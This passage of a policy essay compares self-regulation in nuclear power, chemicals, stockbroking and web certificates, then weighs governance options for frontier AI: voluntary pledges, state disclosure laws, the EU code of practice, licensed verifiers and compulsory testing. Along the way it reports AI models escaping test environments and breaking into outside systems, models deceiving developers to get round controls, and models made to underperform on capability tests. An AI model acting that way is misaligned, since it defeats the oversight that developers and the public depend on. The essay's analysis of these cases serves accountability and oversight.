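Membership does, however, seem to have reduced accidents over the same years, by about 3 a year for every 100 plants on one method of estimation and by 0.66 on another. The results for accidents and pollution probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas lawful pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a code without penalties can help companies do what is already in their interest but does little to protect others.

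The association later required outside certification, with the first audits in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, and a company could pass without reducing its emissions. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect that adding an auditor will make a vague rule effective.

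Responsible Care did benefit the industry. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies more after Bhopal, but less once the programme existed. In the earlier payoff example's terms, the programme reduced x, the loss each company suffers from a rival's breach. That was good for shareholders, but it also weakened one of the reasons for rivals to police one another.

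### Stockbrokers and the power to expel

Federal law generally requires firms that sell shares to the American public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by fees and fines from the firms it regulates. After the crash of 1929, reputable brokers feared both the swindlers who gave them a bad name and direct control by the federal government. Congress offered them a compromise in a 1938 law, which led to the creation of FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared the government's role in this arrangement to a loaded shotgun behind the door.

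FINRA proposes rules and the SEC decides whether to approve them. FINRA's examiners visit firms on a cycle that depends on how risky they seem, and its computers search trading records for signs of fraud. It can fine or suspend an offender, ban a person from the industry or expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with this much power over its members needs public supervision, which takes time.

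Misconduct still persists. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Nobody knows how brokers would behave without FINRA, since hardly any work outside it, but FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, so researchers can at least count the offences.

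NASD's most revealing failure involved an interest its members shared. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for most of the heavily traded shares they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Anyone could have found the pattern in the price data, but NASD, whose job was to look for it, answered largely to the people who profited from it. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the dealers.

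### Web certificates and the public log

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs proof that the site belongs to the bank. The proof is a certificate, a small file that a company called a certificate authority signs after checking who controls the site. Browser makers such as Google, Apple and Mozilla decide which authorities their software accepts. Almost any accepted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so a single careless one puts everybody at risk.

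In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. Somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that anyone can add entries to but nobody can quietly remove them from. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry, traditionally within 24 hours. The website then sends visitors' browsers the timestamps along with the certificate.

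A log combines its entries with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the file changes at all. The log takes a fingerprint of every entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, then of each pair of those, until one fingerprint is left at the top. Altering an old entry would change the top fingerprint, and people who had kept a copy of the original fingerprint would notice. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n fingerprints, so 30 are enough for a billion certificates.

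Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack these timestamps. An authority that issues a bad certificate must therefore log it, where the site's owner can see it, or Chrome will reject it. This is the closest fit between a technical safeguard and a shared norm in any of the four industries, because disclosure no longer depends on anyone's willingness.

Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, was the first big company affected. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec said the certificate was a test and reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then raised its count to more than 2,500. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch. Further questioning revealed that Symantec had supervised its partner companies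 poorly, which the logs alone could not have shown. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business.

In 2024, browser makers punished Entrust for being unreliable, although its failures had no known victim. The company had issued thousands of certificates with technical faults, put off revoking them although the rules required it within days, and broken promises to improve. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, and other browser makers followed. Entrust later sold its public certificate business.

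Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules together in a body called the CA/Browser Forum, but the browser makers have the final say. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to shorten the life of certificates to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject longer ones, and the rest of the industry followed. This is closer to rule by powerful customers than to self-regulation. Google both makes a browser and issues certificates, so it also judges its own competitors.

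In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Deepak Kumar and colleagues (2018) checked certificates against the technical rules and found errors in only 0.02 percent of those issued in 2017, a much smaller share than in 2012. Most of the improvement came from a few large certificate authorities that seldom made mistakes, and many small ones were still careless.

### Ostrom's eight principles

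In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom asked why some communities look after a shared resource for centuries while others ruin it. Her eight design principles are features that the lasting arrangements, such as those for Swiss mountain pastures and Spanish irrigation canals, tended to share. The table gives the principles in plain words, with a judgement of how far each industry's arrangement has them.

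| Principle | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear who belongs and what they share | Yes | Partly: many firms stayed out | Yes, by law | Yes: browser makers keep lists |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Yes: inspectors judge each plant, and dues rise with reactors | Partly: firms set their own targets | Partly: small firms complain of the burden | Partly: one set of rules for all |
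| People under the rules can help change them | Yes | Yes | Partly: the SEC decides | Partly: browser makers can overrule |
| Monitors are members or answer to them | Yes: peers inspect | No: each firm assessed itself | Partly: they also answer to the SEC | Partly: anyone can read the logs |
| Penalties start small and grow | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: warnings, then removal |
| Disputes have a quick, cheap remedy | Partly | Partly | Partly: appeals can take years | Partly: the browser maker decides |
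| Government lets members organise themselves | Yes | Partly: competition law limits penalties | Yes, by law | Mostly |
| Small units work within larger ones | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

INPO scores best and Responsible Care worst. Responsible Care fails on monitoring and penalties, which fits its record on pollution. The web's arrangement scores no better than "partly" on most rows, but its results are at least as impressive as INPO's. It departs from Ostrom's principles by having strangers do the monitoring and a powerful outsider impose the penalty.

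Under Ostrom's principles, governments should leave the members alone, but the stronger industry schemes all had an outside threat behind them. King and Lenox recall that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside coercion, from government or campaigning organisations, as the first thing that works, followed by impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

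The difference comes from who suffers the harm. Fishermen who overfish go hungry themselves, so a rule that serves them also protects the fish. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can do that by improving public perception without reducing pollution. A group can also satisfy most of Ostrom's principles and still conspire against its customers. The Nasdaq dealers would have done well in the table because they knew who belonged, they watched one another's prices, and a dealer who broke the custom could expect complaints from the rest.

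### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few firms, and it would be easy to get their chief executives into one room to hear one another's grades. But American utilities in the 1980s could treat one another's inspectors as colleagues because they mostly sold power in separate territories at prices that regulators set. AI developers compete directly, so an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could take home ideas that made the race faster. INPO's central practice, peer inspection, therefore can't be copied unchanged. The inspectors would have to work for none of the rivals, as embedded evaluators do, and know as much as the people they inspect. INPO secured that expertise by paying industry salaries, which would be much harder in AI.

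Expulsion is also a weaker threat when there are few firms. FINRA can lose one of its thousands of members with little effect, but a pact of four AI developers that expelled one would free a quarter of its members from the rules. Browser makers faced a milder version of this problem with Symantec, because so many websites used its certificates that phasing them out took more than a year. An AI agreement needs penalties that a company can suffer while remaining a member, and INPO's mix of low grades, higher premiums and letters to the board is a better model than FINRA's bans.

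AI changes too quickly for INPO's timetable. A reactor changes little in the two years between inspections, while a developer that released a model every four months would release six in that time. Logging suits fast development much better because the entry comes before the event. In the hacking tests of 2026, for example, Irregular could have declined to start a test until the developer had logged the names of two people who had looked for a route to the internet. The log would also have shown when each company learned of a break-in, which outsiders had to piece together from separate announcements.

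Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Anyone can check a certificate because it is short, public and in a standard format, but a test report on an unreleased model may be full of trade secrets. A developer could log only the report's fingerprint, which would later prove that nobody had changed the report, but not that the report was true or that there had been no other tests.

The web's system also depends on a certificate being useless until a browser accepts it. A model is useful to its developer, and possibly dangerous, long before any outsider has to accept it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Suppliers of computing power are the companies best placed to act as gatekeepers earlier on, but some of them, including Google, build frontier models or own stakes in firms that do. A public log could therefore work well for released models and for tests that involve a supplier, but it would depend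 on the developer's honesty for anything done on the developer's own computers.

All four industries built or rebuilt their safeguards after something had gone badly wrong, and each was able to recover. Waiting to learn from failure is indefensible where a single failure might be permanent. So is INPO's patience at Peach Bottom, where warnings went on for more than two years. For the most dangerous activities, somebody needs the power to stop the work first and argue afterwards, as the NRC had. Entrust is the more useful precedent, because it lost its place for missed deadlines and broken promises before anyone had come to harm. AI developers also make promises with deadlines, and a rule could penalize missing one. The example of the engineers who went to the NRC is worth copying too, since a route for insiders to reach a public body with real power works even without agreement on how to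 measure safety.

The most serious difference may be that AI has no agreed measure of safety. INPO could count emergency shutdowns. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing only because a law required every large factory to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the program, and King and Lenox doubted that a study like theirs would be possible in most other industries. AI developers have no comparable physical quantity to report. Rivals that cannot agree on how to measure results will be tempted to agree on procedures instead, such as having a safety policy and reviewing it every year, and then to hire an auditor to confirm that they have followed them. The chemical industry tried this, with no visible effect on emissions or accidents. A count of how often models get out of their test environments would be a crude measure of safety, but outsiders could use it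 to compare companies if the law required every developer to report it in the same way and made the figures public.

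## Deciding how much government should do

Peer pressure worked best among American nuclear operators and stockbrokers, where a public body could step in when it failed. In December 2026, people still disagreed about how much a public body should do in AI. Four arrangements were in use or under serious discussion, each giving the state a larger role than the one before.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach can lead to |
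|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges, such as the White House accord | Companies and the White House | The company and an auditor it hires | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure laws in California and New York | Each company, which must then publish and follow its own rules | Mainly the public and the company's staff | A civil penalty |
| Co-regulation through the EU's code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting industry and others | The European Commission | A fine, or an order to restrict or withdraw a model |
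| Licensed private verifiers, so far only proposed | Government sets goals and verifiers fill in the detail | Verifiers, under government inspection | Loss of approval for the developer, or of the licence for a lax verifier |

### Pledges made at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short voluntary agreement on AI safety. Its two names have caused some confusion. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for all AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) is therefore discussing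 the same agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which welcomes it for the libertarian Cato Institute as a path to self-regulation.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

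The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

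Speed is the best argument for a pledge. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The realistic alternative in September was therefore probably no national arrangement. The board committee could also help, because a safety team that reports to independent directors can take its warnings to them when executives will not listen. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

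But nobody is required to act if a company breaks its commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members. A company must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the five commitments with dates requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

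The audit is also a weak test. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with feeble controls that work as designed would pass, much as a chemical maker could pass its audit without cutting emissions. The regular meetings on standards could fix this if they produced one minimum standard for all six companies, but the January deadline is for internal standards, which could differ from company to company.

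The other American pledge concerns new models before their release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told several agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. Under this review, the government develops a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

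An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The difference matters to a company that releases a model every four months, since 30 days is a quarter of that interval and 90 days is three quarters. A month may well be enough to test whether a model can hack into a bank, but it is probably too short to learn how the model behaves over long periods of independent work, which the order does not cover anyway.

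It is disputed whether the review is voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes it as a licensing system in practice, while the White House says it is not overseeing all new models. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covered and whether taking part stopped a company from sharing a model with other governments. When a voluntary scheme is secret, companies may feel they cannot refuse, and the public cannot tell what they agreed to. The test may have to stay classified, but the government could publish the rules on who takes part and what follows from a bad result.

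### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months later, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

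| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of the same size |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
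| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who brings the case | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

A safety framework is a company's account of how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, by means such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. California's law requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. It does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. It also protects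 employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no regulator in California approves the framework. A company can therefore loosen it at any time, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. This is still better than a bare pledge, because a company that breaks its commitments also breaks the law, and the public can see when it weakens them.

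The 2026 break-ins expose a weakness in how the law defines an incident. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and took place during a test, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under this part of the law. New York's shorter reporting deadline would not help much, because its amended law largely follows California's wording. Either state could fix this by adding to its list any case in which a model gets into an outside system without permission. These reports would also give rivals and researchers a count of escapes, which they currently lack.

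More basically, disclosure only works if somebody acts on it. A newspaper can report that a company has weakened its framework, but it can't order the company to restore it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends disclosure laws as right for their time. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic backed SB 53, RAISE and a similar bill in Illinois for that reason. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

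### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already has binding rules and uses a code of practice to explain them. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act describes these companies' duties in a few sentences, which the code turns into procedures.

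The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than industry representatives, to chair the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others commented on successive drafts. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, complained that the big developers had privileged access to the drafters, while some of the companies complained that the result was too strict. Complaints from both sides make it less likely that either side dictated the rules, though they don't prove that the rules are fair.

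The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A company that signs it agrees to set out in advance what level of risk it will accept, test each model against that level, and send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model to the AI Office within five days. On a plain reading, this could include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even though nobody was hurt, so the European duty has a shorter deadline and covers more incidents than California's.

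Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that have not signed must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies. The main difference between the code and the White House accord is that a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act, whereas a company that leaves the accord has no remaining duties under it.

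OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The leaders of Meta and xAI later signed the accord in Washington, which is some evidence that they expected it to be little burden.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, and it told signatories that it would not treat incomplete compliance as a breach if they were acting in good faith. That period ended on August 2, 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Four months is too short to judge these powers by the penalties they produce. Under another of its digital laws, the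 Commission fined the social network X in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

That timetable is the strongest objection to the European approach, because developers release new models far faster. The power to order a quick change is therefore more important than the fine, but it will be useful only if the AI Office has enough specialists to judge when to use it. A code also goes out of date, though less badly than a statute, because the Commission can update it without reopening the Act. For now, the code is the most complete working example of a shared norm backed by government, and policymakers elsewhere could copy its safety chapter almost unchanged.

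### Private verifiers with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way round the shortage of public expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops their 2019 paper, they suggest that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms that can show their methods achieve them. Each developer would have to choose one of these firms and obey its rules. The government would inspect the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

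Private regulators are attractive because they would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, and could pay salaries that a government department cannot. They could also work across borders if several governments licensed them. California Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a 2025 bill, included part of this idea. The state would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain protection in court if someone sued over harm its model had caused. The bill stalled that year. Critics objected most to the legal protection, because injured people would have borne the cost of a certifier's mistake.

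Developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient verifier. Suppose a verifier expects to earn $20 million from one developer over the next few years, and has a 50 percent chance of losing that client if it fails the developer's model. Honesty would then cost the verifier $10 million on average. If the government would revoke the verifier's $50 million licence on catching it passing an unsafe model, the government would have to catch at least one such case in five for honesty to pay. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in most industries because there are so few developers that losing one client could ruin a verifier.

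An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor matters. Factories there used to pick and pay their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, found that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and that the plants cut their pollution.

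Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Changing that would need no new law. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let the task force, or an independent body, decide who audits whom. There may be too few qualified evaluators to assign them by lottery, and some will have worked for a rival, but even having someone else choose between two candidates would weaken the auditor's incentive to please the client.

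Better assignment does not solve the other problem with regulatory markets, which is that the government must be able to measure results to tell a good private verifier from a lax one. It could do this for common harms, such as how often models help with fraud, but it cannot wait to see which verifier's clients cause a catastrophe. For the gravest risks, it would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Licensed verifiers can therefore help a competent regulator do more, but they are a poor substitute for one.

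### Whether testing should be compulsory

In June 2026, Amodei proposed going further than any American law. Models above a certain level of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorise private organisations to do it and inspect them, as Hadfield and Clark suggest. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a model's release.

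The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was milder. Politico published a confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web reported the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have stopped a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

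Their criticism seems right about the evaluators. A verifier in the example above with no licence to lose doesn't have $50 million at stake, and it has good reason to please its client. The dispute about the court is harder to settle. "Imminent" is a demanding standard for a model that might help someone build a weapon next year, and a judge would have to rule on technical evidence while the developer waited to launch. But a government that can block a product on its own authority can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract when it drew up the June order. Londono warned that even the voluntary review gave the NSA's director enough discretion to "weaponize" the policy against such companies, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

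A law could meet both concerns by letting the government stop a release at once, as the nuclear regulator stopped Peach Bottom, but only for a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks. To extend the order, officials would have to persuade a judge. A developer that turns out to be right could tolerate losing two weeks. The loss would be much harder to tolerate if officials could renew the order without going to court, so the law would have to forbid that.

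Opponents of licensing also point out that regulators often lack the knowledge to weigh complicated trade-offs, as Amodei himself concedes. Compulsory testing can protect the leading companies, because a test takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's. The White House argued in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". These are good reasons to keep the list of dangers short and the threshold high, but weaker reasons to have no compulsory tests at all, because a threshold set at the frontier applies to only a handful of companies, nearly all of which can afford the tests.

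The aviation comparison should also worry supporters a little. The FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing's staff did so for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that depends on the industry's experts can end up approving products on the industry's word, even when it has full legal power to refuse.

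Timing is another problem, which both sides tend to overlook. Most proposals would test a model just before release, but a licence to release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and a developer may use its best model internally for months before selling it. The accord, though weak, applies during training. A compulsory scheme should start at least as early, for instance when a developer first runs a model with its safeguards off or lets it work unsupervised on the company's own systems.

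### Whether federal law should override the states

Nearly every proposal for a national AI law comes with a proposal to override state laws. The June order builds on one President Trump signed in December 2025 against state regulation of AI, as Lathrop GPM explains in *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*. A president can challenge state laws in court or attach conditions to federal money, but only Congress can replace those laws with a national rule, and it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

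Two House members from different parties released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to EY, it would require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections at frontier developers. In return, it would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

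State laws on frontier models have nearly converged. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, with the same thresholds, and the main duties in both fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Developers of these models therefore do not face the fifty sets of rules that supporters of an override warn about. Those supporters argue that such rules would be wasteful, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and that the strictest state would in effect govern the country. State laws differ more over chatbots and automated decisions, where Duball finds that legislatures have concentrated their efforts. The draft Act would override the frontier-model laws but leave laws on those other uses in place.

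The argument for overriding state law is stronger when testing is compulsory. If five states each required their own 30-day test before release, the delays could add up to five months, and no state would have the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, so a single national test would be better. The case for an override therefore depends on what replaces the state law. Legally binding audits might be a good replacement for SB 53, but the accord would replace a duty that courts can enforce with an unenforceable promise.

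Congress could reduce the risk by setting national minimums for disclosure and whistleblower protection that states may exceed, and reserving a single national rule for testing. It could also delay any override of state law until the federal duty is in force, so that no developer goes a year bound by neither law. SB 53 already contains a more modest solution for incident reports. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so a developer that follows the federal rule files only one report.

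## Writing a rule that can be checked

Somebody has to be able to tell when a developer has broken a rule, whether the rule comes from Congress, a state or the companies themselves. "Develop AI safely" is too vague for that, because a company can always argue that what it did was safe. A rule that outsiders can check needs a measurable trigger, an act the company must then perform, a deadline, and a named person or body to decide whether the company has complied.

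### From a pledge to a rule

In the White House accord, each company promised to make sure that its models do not hack into other systems. The promise applies all the time, so no specific event requires a company to act. The break-ins of 2026 happened while the filters that block hacking requests were switched off, so drafters could make the duty begin whenever a developer plans to run a model without those filters. The developer's computers can record whether the filters are on, whereas people would argue about which models count as "powerful" if the duty depended on that word.

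"Make sure" then has to become something that one person can do and another can confirm. Two engineers who did not build the test environment could search it for a route to the internet and write down what they tried. The search needs a deadline, because a colleague may change the network settings afterwards, and so does the response if a model gets out anyway. Finally, somebody other than the developer has to decide whether the search was good enough. The finished rule might read:

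> In the seven days before running a model with its hacking filters off, a developer must have two engineers who did not build the test environment search it for a route to the internet. If a model reaches an outside system, the developer must stop all such runs within an hour of finding out and tell the system's owner within 24 hours. An outside evaluator that the developer did not choose decides whether the search was adequate and when runs may resume.

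This rule would probably have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, because the route to the internet was open and anyone looking for it should have found it. It probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw. But it would have set a deadline for stopping the tests and warning the victim.

The rule also covers much less than the pledge. A model that broke into a bank during ordinary use, with its filters on, would not violate the rule. Drafters can add rules for other cases, and they should keep the broad pledge for cases nobody foresaw.

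### Choosing the trigger

A trigger for a whole model is harder to write, because nothing as plain as a switch marks the point at which the model becomes dangerous. The main candidate triggers differ in how hard they are to measure, how easily a developer can evade them and how closely they match the actual danger.

| Trigger | Cost | How a developer could evade it | Fit to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
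| Training compute (the number of computing operations) | Low, and known before training starts | Use more efficient training methods | Loose |
| Dangerous-capability tests | High: specialists, time and secure computers | Make little effort to bring out what the model can do, or retest until it passes | Close, but only for dangers that testers have thought of |
| Speed of AI-assisted research | High: needs access to staff and records | Relabel the work or withhold the evidence | Close for runaway self-improvement, poor for misuse |
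| General capability | Moderate | Make the model do badly on the chosen tests | Moderate: able models are not all equally dangerous |

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. But if better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could build an equally able model two years later with less than 10²⁵ operations, which is below both thresholds.

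Regulators could instead limit how much compute a company spends on making its models more capable, but they would need to define that activity. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the only really simple definition counts everything an AI company does. That would include safety research, which a slower pace is supposed to make room for. Westover and Sheffield accept some complexity to exclude it, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference seems right, since regulators know less than the company does about what its researchers are doing.

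Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what people fear, but a single score can mislead. Suppose a duty applies once a model completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model with a 55 percent chance of completing each task will still score below half about one time in five. A developer that runs the test three times and reports the lowest score will escape the duty about half the time, so the rule should count every run. Tests can also become outdated as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

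The speed of AI-assisted research matters because models that help to build better models could make progress too fast for anyone to oversee. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. But outsiders may not be able to see these numbers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the acceleration from inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations also remained very unsure how to interpret that evidence, which makes it a poor basis for triggering a penalty.

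General capability is easier to track from outside, usually with an index that combines many tests. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If so, an index can support a threshold, which only requires ranking models. It is a much weaker basis for a limit on growth such as "no more than ten points a year", because ten points may be a small step at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other.

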